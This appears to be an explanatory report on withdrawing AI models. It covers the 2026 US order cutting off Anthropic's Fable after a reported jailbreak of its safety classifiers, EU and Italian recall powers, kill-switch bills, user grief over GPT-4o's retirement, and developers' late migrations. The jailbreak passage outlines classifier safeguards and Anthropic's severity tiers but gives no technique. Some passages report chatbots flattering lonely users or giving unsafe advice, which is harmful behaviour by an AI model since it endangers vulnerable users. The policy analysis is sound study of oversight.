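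The finding has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. The result also depends on how Anthropic set up the tests, since a weak model can look as capable as a strong one if testers give it a short piece of code that they already know contains a flaw. And the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not what a more determined attacker might have obtained with the same method.

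Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the research and concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive security work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. She had advised on an international agreement that limits exports of weapons and dual-use technology, so she knew both the software and the law. However, Anthropic had given her the research and could choose whom to ask. More than 100 security specialists also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

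The open letter went further than Anthropic did. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It argued that Fable's safeguards kept these abilities out of reach and that the Amazon technique had not exposed them. The government could accept Anthropic's description of Mythos and still doubt the safeguards. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

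The government made its case mainly through officials. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. An official added that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the government did not act against the others.

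The argument for this is reasonable. One company's researchers had found a gap in the safeguards within days of the launch, so hostile governments with more time and people might find a larger one. Anthropic had said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If the model without its safeguards could do as much damage as Anthropic suggested, officials might not want to wait for proof that somebody had bypassed them.

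Anthropic replied that a gap in Fable's safeguards need not lead to anything dangerous. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it called a safety margin. A "minor" jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside this margin. A "narrow harmful" one gets the model to do one dangerous thing, and a "universal" one gets it to do a wide range of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

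A more serious allegation was that attackers had already used the technique. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China, according to Nolan, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Evidence that a hostile group had used the technique would have made the government's case much stronger. Officials could have had intelligence that they did not want to reveal, but the public cannot check this.

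The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable, but Anthropic's source says the demand first came in the 1 p.m. call. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether officials gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the fault. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

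Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received its request before the launch, so it did not have to withdraw a product.

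On the public evidence, the technique that Amazon reported does not seem to have justified cutting off every user, because nothing published shows that it gave access to abilities that other models lacked. This suggests that the government should have tested the claim against other models first, which would probably have taken days. Officials may still have acted in good faith, since they had to judge a report they had received the night before and may have known things that outsiders did not.

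### The price of getting Fable back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think this of the old safeguards, they were praising what another part of the department had treated as a national-security risk.

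The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary programming, so even a small rise in the error rate affects many people. If, for illustration, customers send ten million coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra one in 200, another 50,000 harmless requests a day go to a weaker model. Fable's users had already complained that its safeguards were too strict before the June order led to stricter ones.

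Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help run tests. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing capacity for government tests and research. Some of these commitments extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier.

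In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. An export order about two models therefore gave the government continuing influence over Anthropic's future models.

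Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would help a government explain why it acts on one jailbreak and ignores another, though the companies drafting it are also the ones it would apply to.

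### Is using a model an export?

US export law normally controls goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

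The June letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither fits the order well. The second, for example, concerns military intelligence in those countries, but the order also applied to users such as a Canadian law office.

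The larger difficulty is that a person who sends a question to a model and reads the answer may not have received an export. Anthropic's weights never left its servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export unless the provider also transferred the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

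Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a chatbot's answers with ordinary software. Export rules treat giving a foreign national source code, the version that programmers write, as a release of technology, but not giving them object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. The government might argue that foreign users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a very large number of its answers, a process called distillation. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing a chatbot's answers one.

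Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case on a different theory. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology. This theory would support controlling certain dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

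A government can force a withdrawal even on a weak legal basis, because breaking export rules can be a crime and a company must comply within hours, while a court usually needs weeks or months to rule. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same night. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

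In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

### What the EU AI Act allows

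EU law includes such a process, with separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Under the Act, a "recall" applies to systems already in use, and a "withdrawal" applies to those still in the supply chain.

The company has the first duty to act. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it "as appropriate" if the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules. It must also tell the organisations using the system. If the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities.

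National authorities in the EU can evaluate an AI system that presents a risk. If it breaks the rules, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, they can ban or restrict the system in their own country. Other member states and the European Commission can then object, so a disputed ban does not stand indefinitely without review.

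The provider's duty to correct or recall high-risk systems does not apply yet. The EU had planned to start it on 2 August 2026, but its lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request changes to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

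The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had therefore had the power to request a recall for four months, and it did not have that power when the US government acted against Fable.

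The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but the Commission's power refers to models, so applying these terms to a hosted model takes some interpretation. For Fable, a recall would presumably mean blocking access from the EU through Anthropic's products and API, and possibly requiring European companies to replace Fable in products they had built on it. A request from the Commission would not stop Anthropic from serving customers elsewhere. Anthropic could block most people in the EU by location, which is much easier than checking nationality.

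The Commission can also open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before making a request, and accept binding commitments instead. In June, Anthropic argued its case in calls with US officials on the day of the order. A structured dialogue would have given it a formal procedure for doing so, but would probably have taken more than a day. The procedure seems better suited to a model that repeatedly breaks the rules than to one that attackers are already using.

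### Italy's orders to three chatbots

European privacy law has forced AI products off the market faster than the AI Act has. A national data-protection authority can order a company to stop processing people's personal data. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so such an order effectively forces the company to withdraw the chatbot from that country, even if the authority has never examined the model.

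Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first did this to Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy, because the app had no working age checks and could harm children and emotionally vulnerable adults. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and its age checks were still inadequate.

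The Garante issued its order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. A software fault had also recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing more information about how it used data, letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

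These changes were a small burden for OpenAI compared with losing a large European market. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The order that removed ChatGPT for four weeks therefore had more practical effect than the fine imposed almost two years later.

The third case showed the limits of the method. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but many people in Italy could still use its website. The order also did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that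 people ran on their own computers.

A government's power to force a withdrawal depends heavily on whether the company wants to do business in the country. OpenAI had subscribers in Italy and expected more, so it negotiated. If a company has no local staff or assets and no plans to do business there, the regulator has to rely on app stores and internet providers to block its product. Italy would also have less freedom to act alone against ChatGPT now, because OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, and the Irish authority normally leads on complaints about its use of data.

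### Cars, medicines and models

The United States has no general law that lets an agency recall an AI model because it is unsafe. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, but that is a penalty for breaking other laws.

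For cars, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect after investigating and hearing the company's side. The manufacturer must then tell owners and normally repair the cars for free. Companies begin most recalls themselves, partly because they know the agency could order one. Owners usually get the same car back, and some faults need only a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the warnings in their driver-assistance system through a software update.

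An AI company can also repair a hosted model remotely, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. An order like those used for cars would have required that repair by a deadline, and withdrawal only if the danger was too great to wait. The administration says it asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, but a 90-minute deadline would leave time only to switch a model off.

Medicines are closer to frontier models in one respect, because the maker needs approval before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration generally cannot order a recall of an ordinary prescription drug and has to ask the company for one, but it can withdraw approval after giving the company a chance to be heard. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The June order took effect about as quickly as such a suspension would,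 but the law behind it contained no comparable test of danger to the public and did not entitle Anthropic to a hearing.

Regulators of cars and medicines can also measure danger better, because they can compare a product's crash rate, or the side effects that doctors report, with those of similar products. Nobody has an equivalent record for jailbreaks, and the worst harm that officials fear from a frontier model may happen only once. A legal power to recall models would therefore not settle disputes like the one over Fable unless somebody also decided what evidence would justify a recall.

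*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so officials fall back on emergency export controls and private pressure. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that some restrictions on models might be justified but that Congress should set consistent rules for them.

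### What Congress is considering

Three of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick about Fable introduced bills on 23 July. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The technical requirement matters because a legal order is useless if the company cannot carry it out.

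Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It focused on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and would have set a single national standard to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

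By early December Congress had three more ambitious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

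The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these. It would set no binding federal safety standards, and independent organisations would examine the models. Without a standard, its blocking power would be difficult to use, because the government would have to decide case by case what makes a model too dangerous. The Fable dispute was partly about that decision.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The process would be similar to approval for medicines, except that independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues observe that the Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release, but after the Fable order an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos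 would have to go through the administration first.

A government that approved models before release would still need the power to withdraw them later. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a technique that these tests had apparently missed. A regulator might well have approved Fable on 8 June and received the same report on 11 June, though it would have had its own test results to compare with the report.

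The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with models already in use. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The secretary would also get an emergency power to stop models when, as Rep. Sara Jacobs described it, they "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

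On the public evidence, Fable would probably not have met that test in June. The danger was serious if Amazon's technique gave access to everything Mythos could do, but nobody has shown that it did. The government might still have used the power, since officials believed the danger was real and would have been the first to interpret the test. Much would depend on how quickly a court could review their decision and whether officials had to give the company their evidence.

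If the SAFE AI Act passed, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model without most of the new testing system in place, similar to the situation in June 2026. The Act has only one Republican sponsor so far. All of these proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

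## What do users lose when a model they rely on disappears?

People who lose a model can usually switch to another the same day, often in the same app. But many of GPT-4o's users felt they had lost something the new model could not replace, such as a tool they had learned to work with or a companion they trusted.

### What GPT-4o's supporters missed

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the time OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described depending on the model as a tool. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

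About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 6% expressed both attachment and dependence. Some users had named their chatbot and believed its character existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Two-thirds of the posts expressed neither attachment nor dependence.

Users also objected to losing the choice of model. Lai used word lists to find posts about lost choice and posts about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. About half of 31 posts with words such as "forced" also used it. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into collective protest. This is plausible but hard to establish from word counts, because someone who complains of being forced is likely to mention rights anyway.

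Wu studied the same hashtag over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Wu defined categories and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 15% were mainly about how OpenAI handled the dispute and another 15% about experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2% were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another model. About 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and some gave two.

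| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its conversation | 31% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help or a history of working together | 11% |

Nearly half of the classified posts made a specific demand. Of these, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted it to keep or restore access to GPT-4o. About 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the routing of sensitive messages to other models, and 20% wanted more control over which model they used. Twelve percent asked for a fairer transition, with reasonable notice and adequate replacements. Only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. OpenAI could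 therefore have met some common demands, such as explaining its decisions, and still retired the model.

The percentages are approximate. Wu tested the coding of reasons on 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement between five AI models and one human researcher for the main categories. Wu has not yet tested the coding of themes and demands.

Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all on X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of how OpenAI runs its service.

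Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships. The sample is not enough to test this, since different kinds of people may have posted in each language. Naito also put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese. This may have widened the gap but cannot explain all of it, because about 30 Japanese posts would have to change category to close the gap, and Naito and an AI model disagreed about only 27 posts across both languages.

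None of these studies can show how common such feelings were among GPT-4o's users. People who posted under #keep4o wanted to keep the model, while those who were content with the change had little reason to post. Frequent posters are also counted more than once. The posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and those in Lai's came from only 381 accounts. Even the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's use before its retirement, 100,000 people a day, is about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's sample. The posts are much better evidence of what unhappy users missed than of how many such users there were.

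### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many of GPT-4o's supporters said its successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving the same scripted conversations to GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, and an AI system scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six measures. To score well on empathy, an answer had to recognise and validate the user's feelings.

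| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in safety were not. GPT-5 mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing when someone was in danger, but worse at holding back advice that was harmful or better left to a professional.

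Both differences were much larger in some conversations. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, while GPT-5 mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-5 mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

These results undercut the claim that newer models respond less well to people's feelings. They also add to the safety case for replacing GPT-4o, although its replacement was not safer in every respect. Users who trusted GPT-4o because it told them to see a doctor had some reason to.

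However, this experiment could not test most of the complaints in Lai's and Wu's samples. The scripted user had no history with the model, so the researchers could not measure the loss of a familiar companion. They also did not score warmth or humour separately, and an answer can acknowledge someone's feelings correctly and still seem cold. Complaints about notice and choice would be valid even if the new model were better in every way.

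The test also has weaknesses. The first author's company makes the scoring system, and no human experts checked the scores. GPT-5 mini is one of the smaller models in its family, whereas people who paid for GPT-4o could use larger ones. The researchers used GPT-4o through the API, so they may have tested an older version than the one people missed. Every model averaged nearly 9 for empathy, so the scale may be too coarse to show differences that users notice.

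Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best answers and forgot its poor ones, because its performance varied more. They did not test this on users. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5 mini's, and o4-mini's varied most of all, yet there was no similar campaign for o4-mini. The researchers attribute this to far fewer people having chatted with it.

### Grief for companions on Soulmate and Replika

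Users of companion apps had reacted in similar ways before. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, questioned 58 users of the companion app Soulmate in the days before and after it closed in 2023. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) reported that most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. One user, Mike, told Banks that he felt he was "losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* A few others were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University iSchool, Banks's department. People with strong feelings were probably more willing to answer, so the mix of reactions may have been different among all Soulmate users.

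Most participants coped by saving their companion's character and recreating it on another service, often with the companion's help. Lai found few such attempts among GPT-4o's supporters. If someone believes that a companion is inseparable from one model, a copy on another model is not the same companion. Others were more open to transfers. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who knew of successful transfers to GPT-5 but thought their own would be almost impossible.

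Replika's users kept their companions but lost part of the relationship when the app's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide in February 2023, after the Italian order. Companions that had flirted now replied "let's change the subject". Users reacted so strongly on Reddit that moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared posts from before and after the change and concluded that it had caused mourning and worse mental health.

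The researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. They were volunteers recruited through Reddit forums for enthusiasts, so the result probably overstates how attached the typical user was.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern across many events. The researchers listed 30 changes to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, including closures, new models and limits on conversation. For 19 of these, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change and the two weeks after it. They used software to identify posts and comments that expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts or other distress. They also used three other forums, including one about films, to allow for general trends.

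When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% on average, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. If, say, 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, about 22 would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and its likely range includes no increase. The increases in suicidal language and loneliness were clearly larger when users lost the companion itself or an important way of relating to it.

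These are changes in what people wrote, which may not match changes in their mental health. The researchers also left out most product changes that had not provoked complaints, so the average effect across all product changes is probably smaller.

### Is attachment itself a reason to retire a model?

Some people see users' strong attachment to a model as a reason to withdraw it. If a chatbot flatters lonely people and misses signs of crisis, their distress at losing it may be a symptom of the harm it was doing. Waiting may also make the problem harder to fix. Naito argues that once many users are attached to a model, companies and regulators find it politically and commercially difficult to change it, even for safety reasons.

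Some evidence suggests that AI companions can harm the people who rely on them. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study by some of the same team as *Disrupted Companionship*. Users in that study valued the emotional support, but several kinds of distress became more common in their posts. Do and colleagues also cite a long-term experiment in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, though loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

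The counterargument is that a sudden withdrawal hurts the same vulnerable people it is meant to protect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists as potential harms both that the relationships have no natural end and that a company can end them at any time. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities. They consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors a much-needed measure, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Such measures are common, since half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues listed had a safety or regulatory reason.

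Grief alone cannot settle the argument, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Whether attached users are better or worse off some months after losing the model matters more, but research on withdrawals has mostly covered much shorter periods. The posts Naito studied span two days, and Do and colleagues' data end two weeks after each change. Some kinds of distress in Do and colleagues' data had begun to fade by then, which fits the view that the harm of removal is often brief, although even a short rise in suicidal thoughts can lead to deaths.

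The objection best supports ending access, and the reply best supports ending it carefully. A company can end access carefully by closing the model to new users first, which prevents new attachments while existing users prepare. This does little harm if the main danger is dependence that builds up over months. It is harder to defend if the model is giving dangerous answers now, because each extra week also endangers users who have no attachment to the model and would hardly notice its removal.

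### What makes the loss easier?

Advance notice seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues summarise, people felt less loss when warned that an immersive AI conversation was about to end. The effect was greatest among the most attached participants. But ending a conversation in an experiment is much less serious than ending a relationship that has lasted months.

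Do and colleagues found no clear link between notice and users' immediate reaction, but signs of depression increased more in the following days when notice was inadequate. They counted Soulmate's warning of about a week as adequate, so their results cannot show whether six months is better than two weeks.

Letting users keep the old model alongside the new one for a while gives them time to adjust, and Naito recommends a short overlap. GPT-4o's paying users had both models for about six months after August 2025, yet Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the final retirement in February. The peak does not show that the overlap failed, because many of the people still using GPT-4o by then were probably those who liked it most. Others may have used the time to move on without posting about it.

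The evidence for practical help is somewhat stronger. Do and colleagues looked for measures such as exports of chats, refunds, continued access to an old version and ways to move a companion elsewhere. Companies had offered at least one of these in only eight of the 30 cases. When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more where companies offered none than where they offered some. At the estimated rate of decline, this difference would have disappeared after about ten days. There were too few cases to tell which measures worked. Companies that offer help may also treat their users better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

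An export lets users keep their conversations and use them to try to rebuild a companion elsewhere. Inflection, for example, offered one to users of its chatbot Pi when it turned to business products. Exports are less useful to people who think their companion cannot exist outside a particular model. Exports could even prolong some users' distress, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to undo it. OpenAI may have encouraged this belief when it restored GPT-4o after the first protest.

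Continued paid access preserves more than an export does, but it excludes people who cannot pay and only postpones the loss if the company later retires the model. Luka went further in March 2023, when it let everyone who had joined Replika before that February return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues expected such an option to reduce grief, because people who can go back may not feel they have lost their original companion. A company that removed a feature because it was unsafe could not offer this option without bringing back the danger.

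A company can offer everyone personality settings at little cost, as OpenAI did with its newer models, and these might satisfy people who mainly missed GPT-4o's tone. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that GPT-4o's supporters still found GPT-5.2 too different, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed. If those safeguards work as intended, no personality setting should restore everything these users miss.

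Users may also cope better if they have some control over the ending. Poonsiriwong and colleagues saw more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves, although many may already have been ready to leave. The researchers recommend that companies say plainly what is changing and whether it is permanent, and give users a chance to say goodbye. Their mock-ups include a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan is clear to users from the start. When the researchers wrote, no major companion platform had designed such an ending.

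Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people in good mental health may be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, while others could grieve as they would for a friend. Banks warns that those who grieve may get no support if the people around them do not recognise the loss as real.

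## What happens to software and research built on a retired model?

A program that depends on a retired model keeps sending it requests until somebody changes the code, often weeks later. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim, a business researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, measured this delay using public records of changes to open-source software.

### How late do developers switch?

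Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved changes to a project, each with a short explanatory message). The search ran from 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim compared their messages with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. A commit matched if its message named a retired model or service and included a word such as "migrate" or "replace". Kim removed commits that moved to the retired model from an older one, which left 5,139 matches. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

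A message can name a retired model even if the project never used it, so two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matching messages. They agreed that only 62% described a move away from the model. Many of the others described updates to a list of available models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw count overstated how many developers had acted in time.

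Kim corrected for this by giving less weight to groups of commits with more false matches. This raised the estimated share of moves made after the shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a likely range of 79% to 84%. As an illustration, 100 matches in the raw data would include 72 from after the shutdown and 28 from before it. If 70% of the later matches and 40% of the earlier ones were genuine, about 50 later moves and 11 earlier ones would remain, which makes the later share 82%.

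The median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late changes, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the share of late changes was 73% for both the first retirement and later ones, though changes for the later retirements came sooner after the shutdown.

A late change does not always mean a product had broken. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to live software, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier, and others may have left the fault out of the message. If 82% of changes are late and 40% of those are repairs, only about a third of all changes clearly fixed something a shutdown had broken.

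Kim could study only public code with messages that named the old model. This leaves out most companies' private software, where paying customers would quickly report a fault, and abandoned projects, which never switch models.

### Does longer notice help?

Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% of migrations away from them were late. About 13% of migrations were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chatbots that OpenAI shut down in August 2026 after a year's notice.

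Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which works with odds. Here the odds are the share of late migrations divided by the share of timely ones. The coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period was −1.36, so multiplying the notice by *k* multiplies the odds of a late migration by *k* to the power −1.36. If a provider triples its notice from 60 to 180 days, the odds change by a factor of

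3^(−1.36) ≈ 0.22.

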